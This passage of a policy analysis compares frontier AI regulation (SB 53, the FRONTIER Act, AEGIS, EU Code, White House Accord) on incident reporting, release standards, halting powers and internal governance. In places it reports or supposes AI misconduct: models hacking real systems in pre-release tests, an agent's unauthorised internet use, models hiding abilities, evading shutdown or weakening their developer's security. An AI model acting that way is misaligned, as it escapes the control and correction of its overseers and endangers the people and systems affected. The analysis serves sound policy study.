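OES has a portal where labs and members of the public can submit reports in confidence. *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the OES web page that links to the portal, gives no figures on the reports received. SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and OES must report on incidents annually from 1 January 2027. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

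The annual report may not settle that. OES must anonymise and combine the information, which is difficult with so few labs. If it received one report in 2026, almost any detail could identify the company. It could also receive none even if every lab obeyed the law, because the definition is so narrow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

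Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of aviation events that hurt nobody through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send in roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing them. The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. It also waives penalties for many accidental violations if the person reported within ten days, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Aircraft operators have a separate duty to notify accident investigators immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents.

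A similar scheme for AI could let individual engineers report near misses, and it could protect a lab from penalties for harmless incidents that the lab reports promptly. It should not protect a lab that hides an incident. Removing names from reports would provide less anonymity than it does in aviation, because readers could often guess which of a handful of labs was involved.

### False statements and redactions

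These documents are of little use if a lab can lie in them. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a lab makes them, including in a blog post or an interview, and exempts only statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith. The ban in the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives covers only transparency reports, and a lab violates it only if it "knowingly" makes an inaccurate statement or conveys a false impression.

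Suppose a lab's transparency report says that monitoring covers all internal tests, when it covers 60% of them. The manager who wrote this sincerely believed it but never checked. The lab has probably broken California's law, which does not excuse a sincere belief that was unreasonable. It has not violated the July text, which prohibits only "knowingly" false statements, because nobody knew that this one was false. The word "knowingly" therefore gives labs a reason to leave their claims unchecked. The July text also repeats California's good-faith exception, but the exception adds almost nothing unless "knowingly" is deleted, since a person can hardly tell a deliberate falsehood in good faith.

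The July clause's narrower reach also matters. It would not apply if the same manager deliberately made the same claim at a press conference. It would not cover a false statement in the framework or an incident report either, although other federal law punishes deliberate lies to government agencies.

Labs also have legitimate reasons to leave things out, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The lab must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The July bill adds the lab's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the list, which could cover most of a document about preventing risk, but it also requires the lab to send the Under Secretary an unredacted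 copy. SB 53 doesn't require this, so a California official who suspects that a redaction hides a bad result has to find another way to get the original.

A drafter could list facts that a lab may never redact: which dangers it tested for, whether the model crossed a danger threshold, and whether outsiders took part in the testing. The lab could disclose how often its safeguards failed and still withhold the prompts that defeated them.

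### Limits on compelled speech

A lab could challenge these duties under the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. They are much more suspicious of laws that make a business give opinions.

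In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. That part made large social media companies report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court suggested that the state could instead have asked whether a company moderated a category, without making it publish a definition. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks earlier, the same court blocked a duty on online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments went to the Attorney General on request and were not public, so keeping a report confidential doesn't by itself avoid a First Amendment problem.

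The framework duty is probably the part of SB 53 most open to legal challenge, because it makes a lab describe how it defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk. A lab could argue that this is as contested as the meaning of disinformation. California could reply that a lab is describing how it keeps its own product safe, using thresholds it chose itself, while the social media companies in *X Corp.* had to describe how they treat other people's speech. That puts the state in a better position than it had in that case, but it could still lose.

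Another California law, AB 2013, requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compelled speech and exposed trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district judge declined to block the law while the case continued, which gives some support to the legality of requiring factual disclosure. That ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional, and a summary of data is easier to defend as fact than a judgement about catastrophe.

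Drafters can reduce the risk by asking for facts. "State whether the model exceeded any threshold in your framework, and give the test results" is safer than "explain whether the model poses an unacceptable risk". Incident reports are easier to defend, since they mostly record what happened and when. If drafters put the duty to file them in a separate section, and add a clause that keeps the rest of the act in force if a court strikes down one part, that duty would survive even if the framework duty failed.

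## Writing duties about release, internal use and stopping

A lab can test a model thoroughly, honestly report that it poses serious risks, and release it anyway. Whether the law allows this depends on the few words in each text that define unacceptable risk, and on who applies them.

An invented model helps to compare those words. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance, during a year on the market, of helping someone start an epidemic that does $1 trillion in harm. (The US Department of Transportation values a life at a little over $13 million when it weighs safety rules, so this is about 75,000 deaths.) The expected harm is

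0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The lab expects $20 billion in benefits, mostly to its users. It could halve the risk with a filter that costs $50 million, but it hasn't installed one.

The table starts with the texts that leave most to the lab.

| Text | Words that govern release | May the lab release the model? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | The lab describes how it reviews risks and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" | Yes, unless its own framework says otherwise |
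| FRONTIER Act, July text (proposed) | Benefits must "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk" | Yes, and it passes the test easily |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories proceed only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable" | Depends on criteria that the lab writes |
| RAISE Act as first passed (never took effect) | No deployment "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Probably not without the filter |
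| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No release or ordinary use "if there is an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Probably not without the filter |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models must meet federal standards | No, if the standard is stricter than 1 in 1,000 |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | A licence before release | Not until it has the licence |

Under SB 53, the lab could release this model if its framework forbids release above a 1% chance of catastrophe, or if its framework gives no figure. The Code also lets the lab write its own criteria, but they must include measurable levels of risk and a safety margin. A signatory that finds the risk unacceptable must fix the problem before going ahead.

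The lab might be able to avoid the question under the American texts that use the term "catastrophic risk". These texts cover only a "foreseeable and material" risk, and none of them sets a probability above which a risk is material. A lab that considers a 1 in 1,000 chance immaterial could leave the epidemic out of its assessment.

### Why the two bans fell

SB 1047 defined critical harm as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, along with other harms of similar gravity. Its supporters, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that labs had already promised to manage these dangers and that a law should hold them to it before a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Opponents said that Congress should handle such risks, that developers of open-weight models can't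 control how others use them, and that nobody could predict what a court would call unreasonable. In his veto message, Governor Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. Supporters argued that a lab that finds an unreasonable risk in its own tests shouldn't be free to release the model after filing the right documents. Industry groups again objected to the vague standard and to separate rules in each state. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text that dropped the ban and was much closer to California's, and she presented the common benchmark as an advantage.

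The complaint about vagueness was only partly fair, because American courts have judged "unreasonable" risks in negligence cases for more than a century. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the loss, L. The hypothetical model's filter costs $50 million and reduces expected harm by $500 million (0.0005 × $1 trillion), so leaving it out is unreasonable.

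Once the lab installs the filter, it can probably release the model under the same formula. Holding the model back would forgo $20 billion in benefits to avoid only the remaining $500 million of expected harm. A court might give more weight to a catastrophe than the formula does, but on this reading the bans were less drastic than either side suggested. Timing is a harder problem, because a lab has to guess P before it releases a model, whereas negligence courts usually judge an accident after it has happened.

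The idea returned in Congress in September 2026. Reuters reported that senators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a lab was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. What would count as reasonable was still unclear. President Trump said existing powers were enough.

### What a balancing test lets through

The hypothetical model passes the July FRONTIER Act's test by 20 to 1, even though its possible harm is a thousand times the bill's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. It also passes without the filter. The test compares total benefits with total risk, so a very useful model can pass even if the lab skips a cheap precaution.

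The answer depends on three estimates, and the lab has most of the information for each. The expected harm equals the benefits at a probability of $20 billion ÷ $1 trillion, or 2%. If the true chance is 3% and the lab reports 0.1%, the model should fail but passes. Nobody can check a figure like 0.1% against experience, because no model has caused such an epidemic. The benefit figure is also uncertain. A rival's model might provide most of the same benefits. This release would then add perhaps $2 billion, and the threshold for failing would drop to 0.2%.

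If models are judged one at a time, every release can pass while the combined risk grows. If five labs each release four such models a year for ten years, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing an epidemic, the chance of at least one epidemic is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

Failing the test isn't an offence, either. Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a licensed outside assessor judges whether a very large lab meets the standard, and the lab must describe the corrective action it "has taken or intends to take". A lab that refuses to answer breaks the law. But if it answers that it will do nothing, the penalty clause doesn't clearly apply, because no clause requires the lab to pass. The assessor must alert the Commerce Secretary only if the failure poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill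 leaves the release decision with companies that have a strong incentive to release. That criticism is slightly too strong for the largest labs, because outside assessors must judge them, but the companies do decide whether to release.

A drafter who wants to keep the balancing test could add two conditions. The lab must have taken every precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents, and the chance of harm above $100 billion must be below a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. The invented model would fail both. The second condition still needs an honest estimate, so someone other than the lab should make it.

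Federal standards, as in the SAFE draft, would move that choice to officials, but the wording has to make passing the tests compulsory. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal testing programme. A lab can comply by handing over its model and still get terrible results. Unless "compliance" includes passing, such a ban only guarantees that the government sees the results.

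### Powers to stop a model

A release standard applies when a lab is deciding whether to release a model. A halting power covers cases where that decision turns out to be wrong, or where the danger comes from a model the lab never planned to release.

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | "imminent catastrophic risk" | Covered, as is development |
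| AEGIS, Anthropic's draft | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a listed cause | Covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | An incident, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or loss of control | Not covered |

The AEGIS row is based on CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms* gives the triggers for the Kill Switch Act. That act sets much lower thresholds than the other two, but officials would have to wait for an incident. The incident need not involve injury, since a model's attempt to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown order would count.

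The first two rows depend mostly on the meaning of "imminent". The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition requires the chance to exist now, but the disaster can be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend the invented model on its first day. A lab would reply that "imminent" ordinarily means the disaster is close, and a judge might well agree.

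Under the lab's reading, the power would be useless against slow dangers. A model that quietly weakens its developer's security, or helps with a weapon that takes two years to build, may not pose an imminent disaster until it's too late to prevent one. The reading could also rule out stops that are justified by a small chance of great harm. Stopping the invented model for 45 days would cost about $2.5 billion in lost benefits, which is worth paying to avoid a 0.25% chance of $1 trillion in harm, but few people would call a 1 in 400 chance imminent.

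Workplace-safety law has a better definition of imminent danger. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 lets a court act on a danger that could kill or seriously harm someone immediately, or before the agency could remove it "through the enforcement procedures otherwise provided". Whether a danger is imminent therefore depends partly on how fast ordinary enforcement works. For AI, a drafter could write "a risk that the developer's next scheduled assessment would come too late to prevent".

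Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary first issues a provisional order, normally after giving the lab notice and a chance to fix the problem, though the Secretary can skip this if there is no time. The order takes effect as soon as the lab receives it. The lab has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs written findings, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed on new findings. Only the federal district court in Washington can review it, and the court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

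These deadlines could leave the government unable to keep a model switched off. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. If the lab asks for a hearing on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40, five days remain to issue the final order. If the Secretary misses that deadline, the lab can switch the model back on, and the Secretary can't stop it again unless the facts change. A clause would prevent this by extending the provisional order for, say, 14 days when a hearing runs late.

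Other parts of the section are carefully drafted. An order can apply to particular users, uses or safeguards, so the Secretary doesn't have to shut down an entire product. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models that learn substantially from its outputs, so a lab can't get around a suspension by distilling the model into a new one. But an order can't recall copies of weights the lab has already published.

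AEGIS makes stopping a model harder than FRONTIER does. Thezvi's blog post *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Nathan Calvin's objection that Commerce would have to show that no alternative would prevent the disaster, and that the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who agrees that the power is weaker than FRONTIER's but sees a possible reason for this, since a president who disliked a particular lab could easily abuse a broad shutdown power.

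Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the court's role by comparing it to urgent workplace-safety cases. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue in court afterwards. The workplace comparison supports a compromise. Under the 1970 act, a judge can grant an order without notifying the employer, but the order lasts at most five days. An AI law could let Commerce stop a model immediately and require a judge to confirm the order within five days. A wrongful stop of the hypothetical model would then cost under $300 million.

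The SAFE draft sensibly has the Commerce Secretary's halting power take effect about 18 months before most of its other measures, since an agency can write an order long before it can build a testing programme. But during those 18 months, the Secretary would have few independent ways to find out when to use that power.

### June 2026: stopping a model without a purpose-built law

The US government has already used a law meant for something else to force a lab to withdraw its best models. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models, amid worries about cyberattacks. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic cut off everyone because it feared breaking the order by accident. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would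 let Washington block?* reports that access stopped on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and users got the models back on 1 July.

The episode proves that the government can stop a model quickly, but it also shows that export law is badly suited to the problem. Export controls restrict which people get a technology, so an order under them naturally divides users by nationality. A lab can't easily check nationality for millions of accounts, and an American criminal is as dangerous as a foreign one. A FRONTIER order would have had to describe the dangerous conduct and state what would end the suspension.

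That bill would also make its emergency power the only way for federal officials, including the president, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of what happened in June. The rule applies only if officials act wholly or substantially on that ground, so an administration could avoid it by citing espionage, or cyberattacks too small to count as catastrophic. Officials would then have more freedom to act against a smaller danger than a larger one.

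Also in June, Trump signed an executive order asking labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft had said 90 days. The National Security Agency sets a classified threshold for which models are covered, and agencies help choose the partners who get them first. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

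A voluntary scheme can still be hard to refuse. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress sees this as government approval in practice. If so, the approval has no published standard, no deadline that binds the government and no appeal. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House was by then also considering an independent body to vet models.

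### Use inside the lab

Duties triggered by release don't cover a model that only a lab's own staff use, even if it writes the lab's code, searches the lab's systems and helps train the next model.

SB 1047 covered internal use by banning risky use of a model for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. SB 53 requires only that a lab's framework describe how the lab reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The act doesn't define "extensively", so a lab could give a new model to 300 engineers for two months and call it a trial. The July FRONTIER Act drops the word, so the framework must cover any decision to use a model internally. It also requires assessors to examine internal use at very large labs, but they only have to report once every six months, so a lab could use a model heavily between reports.

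European law may cover even less. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that the AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before a product reaches the market. The Code's rule on acceptable risk mentions development and use as well as sale. But the Code exists to help companies comply with the Act, so a lab could argue that neither covers a purely internal model.

Drafters can avoid words like "extensively" by regulating what the model is allowed to change. One possible clause is "A developer shall not let a frontier model change code, model weights or security settings on the developer's systems until that version has passed the tests in Schedule C." An inspector could check the model's permissions against the dates of the tests. The clause wouldn't cover a model that persuades an engineer to make the change, so the developer would also need to review important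 changes that a model proposes.

### Limits on the pace of development

The SAFE draft's limits on how fast capabilities may grow would apply beyond individual models. The argument for these limits is that safeguards take time to develop and test. If a model's abilities double while the lab is still studying the previous version, each assessment is out of date by the time it is finished.

The rate is hard to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are no metrics yet for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Scores on ordinary benchmarks are easier to collect, but the same ten-point gain may matter a great deal for security on a hacking test and not at all on a mathematics test.

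Training compute is easier to count, but a limit on it doesn't restrict gains from better training methods. Suppose the law lets each lab double its largest training run every year. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for the same performance every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, each operation becomes 2^(12/8), or 2.8, times as effective in a year. The lab's effective compute then grows 5.7 times. To let effective compute only double, an agency would have to make the lab shrink its training runs by about 30% a year, and revise that figure whenever methods improved faster.

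Labs can't easily limit the pace of development by agreement. Huijts notes that coordinating on pace could raise problems under EU competition law, especially if it restricted innovation or disadvantaged new companies. A statutory limit would not depend on rivals making a deal. Cimino said that Anthropic was still exploring how a government might adjust the industry's pace. According to thezvi, eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring the company from creating models capable of recursive self-improvement until it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

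### The case for approval, and the objections

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, published in Common Dreams, argues for licensing because insurance and compensation funds assume that a company can pay for harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a large enough catastrophe. Requiring approval also shifts the burden of proof to the lab, which has to prove that its model is safe enough, whereas under a ban on unreasonable risk the government has to prove that a model is dangerous.

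*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a scheme modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A lab would need permission before a large training run, and would have to submit its timeline, security measures and forecast of the model's abilities. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the lab would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model passed, the regulator would issue a document stating how the lab could deploy it and what the lab must keep doing afterwards. Because oversight would start before training, the regulator could also address theft and internal use.

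*Certified Safe* supports its choice of aviation as a regulatory model by citing two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Later and foreign crashes weaken that evidence. A collision over Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, though it had more to do with air traffic than with aircraft design. The American figures also exclude the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes abroad, which killed 346 people in an aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration had certified after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. *Certified Safe* also questions whether anyone can yet write a complete list of requirements for an AI model or design reliable experiments to test them.

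Delay is a serious objection to a 90-day review. If the invented model's benefits arrive evenly over a year, the review postpones about $4.9 billion of them, while the expected harm is only $1 billion. On those numbers, the review isn't worth the delay even if it removes all the risk. Supporters have to argue that the 0.1% estimate is unreliable, that society should pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, or that most of the review can happen during training. The last approach is the easiest to write into law, and if it left only a 10-day final check, it would postpone about $550 million of benefits.

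The law also has to say what happens if the regulator is late. Under the US drug law of 1938, a company could sell a new drug if the government didn't object within a set period, initially 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the official who handled the thalidomide application, kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. In 1962 Congress required explicit approval instead. A frontier AI law that treats the regulator's silence as consent would rely on having an official as persistent as Kelsey, while one that treats silence as refusal would let an understaffed agency block every release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports compulsory vetting, says that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for the job.

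Slow approval would also favour established companies, which can more easily wait. The commentator amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, compares this to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months. Requiring approval only from the companies that spend the most would protect most newcomers, but it would also exempt a small company with a very dangerous model.

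Political misuse is harder to prevent. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute told The Register that letting officials help choose a lab's first partners could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. A licence would give officials more power over a lab than they have now, but if the standard were published, the lab could at least show a court that it had met the conditions.

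The July FRONTIER Act gives its emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee, who must consult the new Under Secretary but can ignore the advice. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only "if the Secretary has published methods bearing on the finding". A Secretary who has not published any can therefore skip the assessment. Deleting that condition would force the Secretary to put a technical case in writing, which the lab could challenge in court.

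## Placing duties on people and bodies inside the company

A release rule binds "the developer", but particular people decide whether to release a model. A head of product might own 0.1% of a lab and stand to earn a $2 million bonus if a model ships this quarter. If the release breaks SB 53 and the lab pays the maximum penalty of $1 million, this person's share of the loss is $1,000, so the penalty barely changes their incentive to ship. An engineer on the safety team may know that the model failed a test but still have no power to delay the release.

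The duty is more likely to affect the decision if one person has the job of checking the model, the authority to stop it, and something to lose by getting it wrong. Before the Hugging Face breach, one OpenAI team had seen a warning sign in May and another had handled an outage in July. An officer who heard from both teams might have connected the two events.

Drafters have several ways to put duties inside a company, and the main texts use them unevenly.

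| Device | SB 53 (in force) | EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | White House Accord (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsible officer | Not required | Executives who own the risks, and a separate one who monitors them | Not required |
| Signed personal certification | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Internal oversight team | Only if the lab's framework provides for one | Internal audit function or equivalent | Required |
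| Board committee | Only if the lab's framework provides for one | Required, or another independent body | Required |
| Person or body with power to stop a release | Only if the lab's framework names one | Not specified | Not specified |
| Protected channel for staff | Required by statute | Listed as a sign of a healthy risk culture | Not among its four layers |

### Officers, teams and committees

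The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires only that a large lab's framework describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices". The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives has nearly the same item. A lab could satisfy either with a sentence saying that its safety team oversees the framework. As with testing, a more careful promise carries more legal risk. If the lab writes that it will release no model without the chief safety officer's approval, skipping that approval violates SB 53.

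The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is much more specific. It describes a structure that a lab can adopt to count as having allocated responsibility properly. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and can't also run research or product development. A board committee oversees these arrangements, and a head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether they are adequate.

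The lab must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. A risk team that has to ask the product team for chips can't test on its own schedule. But the structure doesn't give the risk executive a veto. The Code forbids a lab to proceed when risks are unacceptable, but the head of research could be the one who decides whether they are. The lab must record its key decisions and show the records to the EU's AI Office on request, so officials might learn afterwards who decided.

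The White House Accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page, and notes that President Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing". It has four layers:

- controls that monitor models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
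- an outside auditor who checks them independently
- an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

CNA (2026) reports that administration officials and the companies set deadlines on 3 December 2026. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They made a weaker promise about the board committee, saying only that they "will aim to" have it meet to review compliance by that date.

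The internal team could start work a month before it has any minimum standards to check against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't specify a single testing method, so the standards may also differ between labs. Under the wording quoted by The Western Journal, the team is meant to ensure that "any issues are remediated", but it has no deadline for doing so. A lab could release a model in March, fix its monitoring in June and still claim to have met its commitment.

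A board committee can have the power to halt a release but may find that power hard to use. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's Attorney General secured terms that let the company's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he was back within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. That dispute wasn't about a particular release, but a committee that blocked a lucrative model could face similar pressure from staff who own shares.

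### Protecting staff who object

An officer or committee also needs to hear about problems, and SB 53 does more on this than on governance. A lab may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate it. This protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the lab has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

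Covered employees under SB 53 are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds this definition unclear. A broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. Contractors, whom labs often hire to attack models in tests, probably have neither protection.

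These limits could have mattered at OpenAI in May. An engineer who worked on training might not have been a covered employee. Even a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to link an agent's unauthorised internet use to a catastrophic risk or to a breach of the act. A drafter could protect "any person, including a contractor, who reports the failure of a safeguard on a frontier model". People could then report a problem without first estimating how many deaths it might cause.

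A large lab must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. It must give whoever files a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the report accuses. Directors who have received a warning will find it hard to claim later that they knew nothing. But a report filed the day after a quarterly briefing may not reach them for three months, and by then the model may be on sale.

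The Institute for Law & AI also notes that employees need only good faith to use the anonymous channel, but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. In a team of six, someone who uses the channel may well lose their anonymity. If the lab then fires them, and their worry was sincere but poorly supported, they have no claim under the act even though they used the channel correctly.

The rule on proof favours employees. Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state's own penalty for retaliation is only $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit matters more.

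Protection alone may not persuade many people to speak. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees brought 17% of them to light. Of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where federal law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud. SB 53 lets a court award legal fees to an employee who sues successfully, but it offers no reward.

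### Signatures and named managers in other industries

After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to personally certify each quarterly and annual report and to state that they have evaluated the controls behind it. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they did so wilfully. Section 404 also requires managers to assess the company's financial controls every year.

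Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) has the best design of the studies on these duties. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay compliance with section 404, so Iliev compared companies close to that threshold. Those that had to comply reported more cautious earnings, which suggests that the duty changed what managers did. Complying also roughly doubled their audit fees and, on balance, reduced the market value of small firms.

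Managers may have partly switched to a different kind of manipulation. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*, found that manipulation through accounting choices fell after 2002, while manipulation through business decisions, such as cutting research to meet a profit target, rose. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes after the scandals may explain part of the shift. A lab whose officer certifies only public releases might similarly take more risks with internal use.

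Certificates also missed many problems. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) found that, among companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, only about a third had disclosed the weakness at the time. Proving that an executive lied is even harder. Five former finance chiefs of the hospital company HealthSouth pleaded guilty over a $2.7 billion fraud, but a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive tried under the act, who denied knowing about the fraud. If a certificate covers only what an officer knows, the officer faces less legal risk by knowing less. Drafters can avoid this by listing the checks the officer must make before signing.

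Britain's Senior Managers Regime for banks, which began in 2016, depends less on what a manager knew. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. This is weak evidence because the firms were answering their own regulator and there was no comparison group.

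In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Five years later, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he hadn't done enough to make sure that the main supplier was ready. His position resembles that of someone deciding whether to release an AI model, because he was a technical executive with a launch date and an assurance that he should have checked. Regulators also fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower.

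### When an office is only for show

Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) gives the main reason to doubt all these devices. Edelman studied how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law, which banned discrimination but didn't make clear what employers had to do, and which the government enforced weakly. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written policies. Researchers call this symbolic compliance, because these measures showed respect for the law without necessarily changing whom the organisation hired or promoted.

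Edelman tracked when organisations created the offices, but not what the offices achieved. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, measured results at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. Making particular staff or committees responsible for diversity led to broader gains for women and Black Americans in management than diversity training or evaluating managers did. This suggests that an office can make a difference if someone in it is responsible for a result.

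Frontier AI law has the features that worried Edelman. The phrase "internal governance practices" could mean almost anything, and no California official can demand better practices. The danger extends beyond employment law. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where serious safety problems persisted beneath formal compliance procedures.

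Research is mixed on how much corporate privacy officers influence product design. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading chief privacy officers for *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) and found that vague law had made them more powerful. Companies couldn't be sure what the Federal Trade Commission would treat as unfair next, so they gave these officers access to senior management and a role in designing products. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), Waldman interviewed engineers and others who built products, and found that the officers' ideas often didn't reach them.

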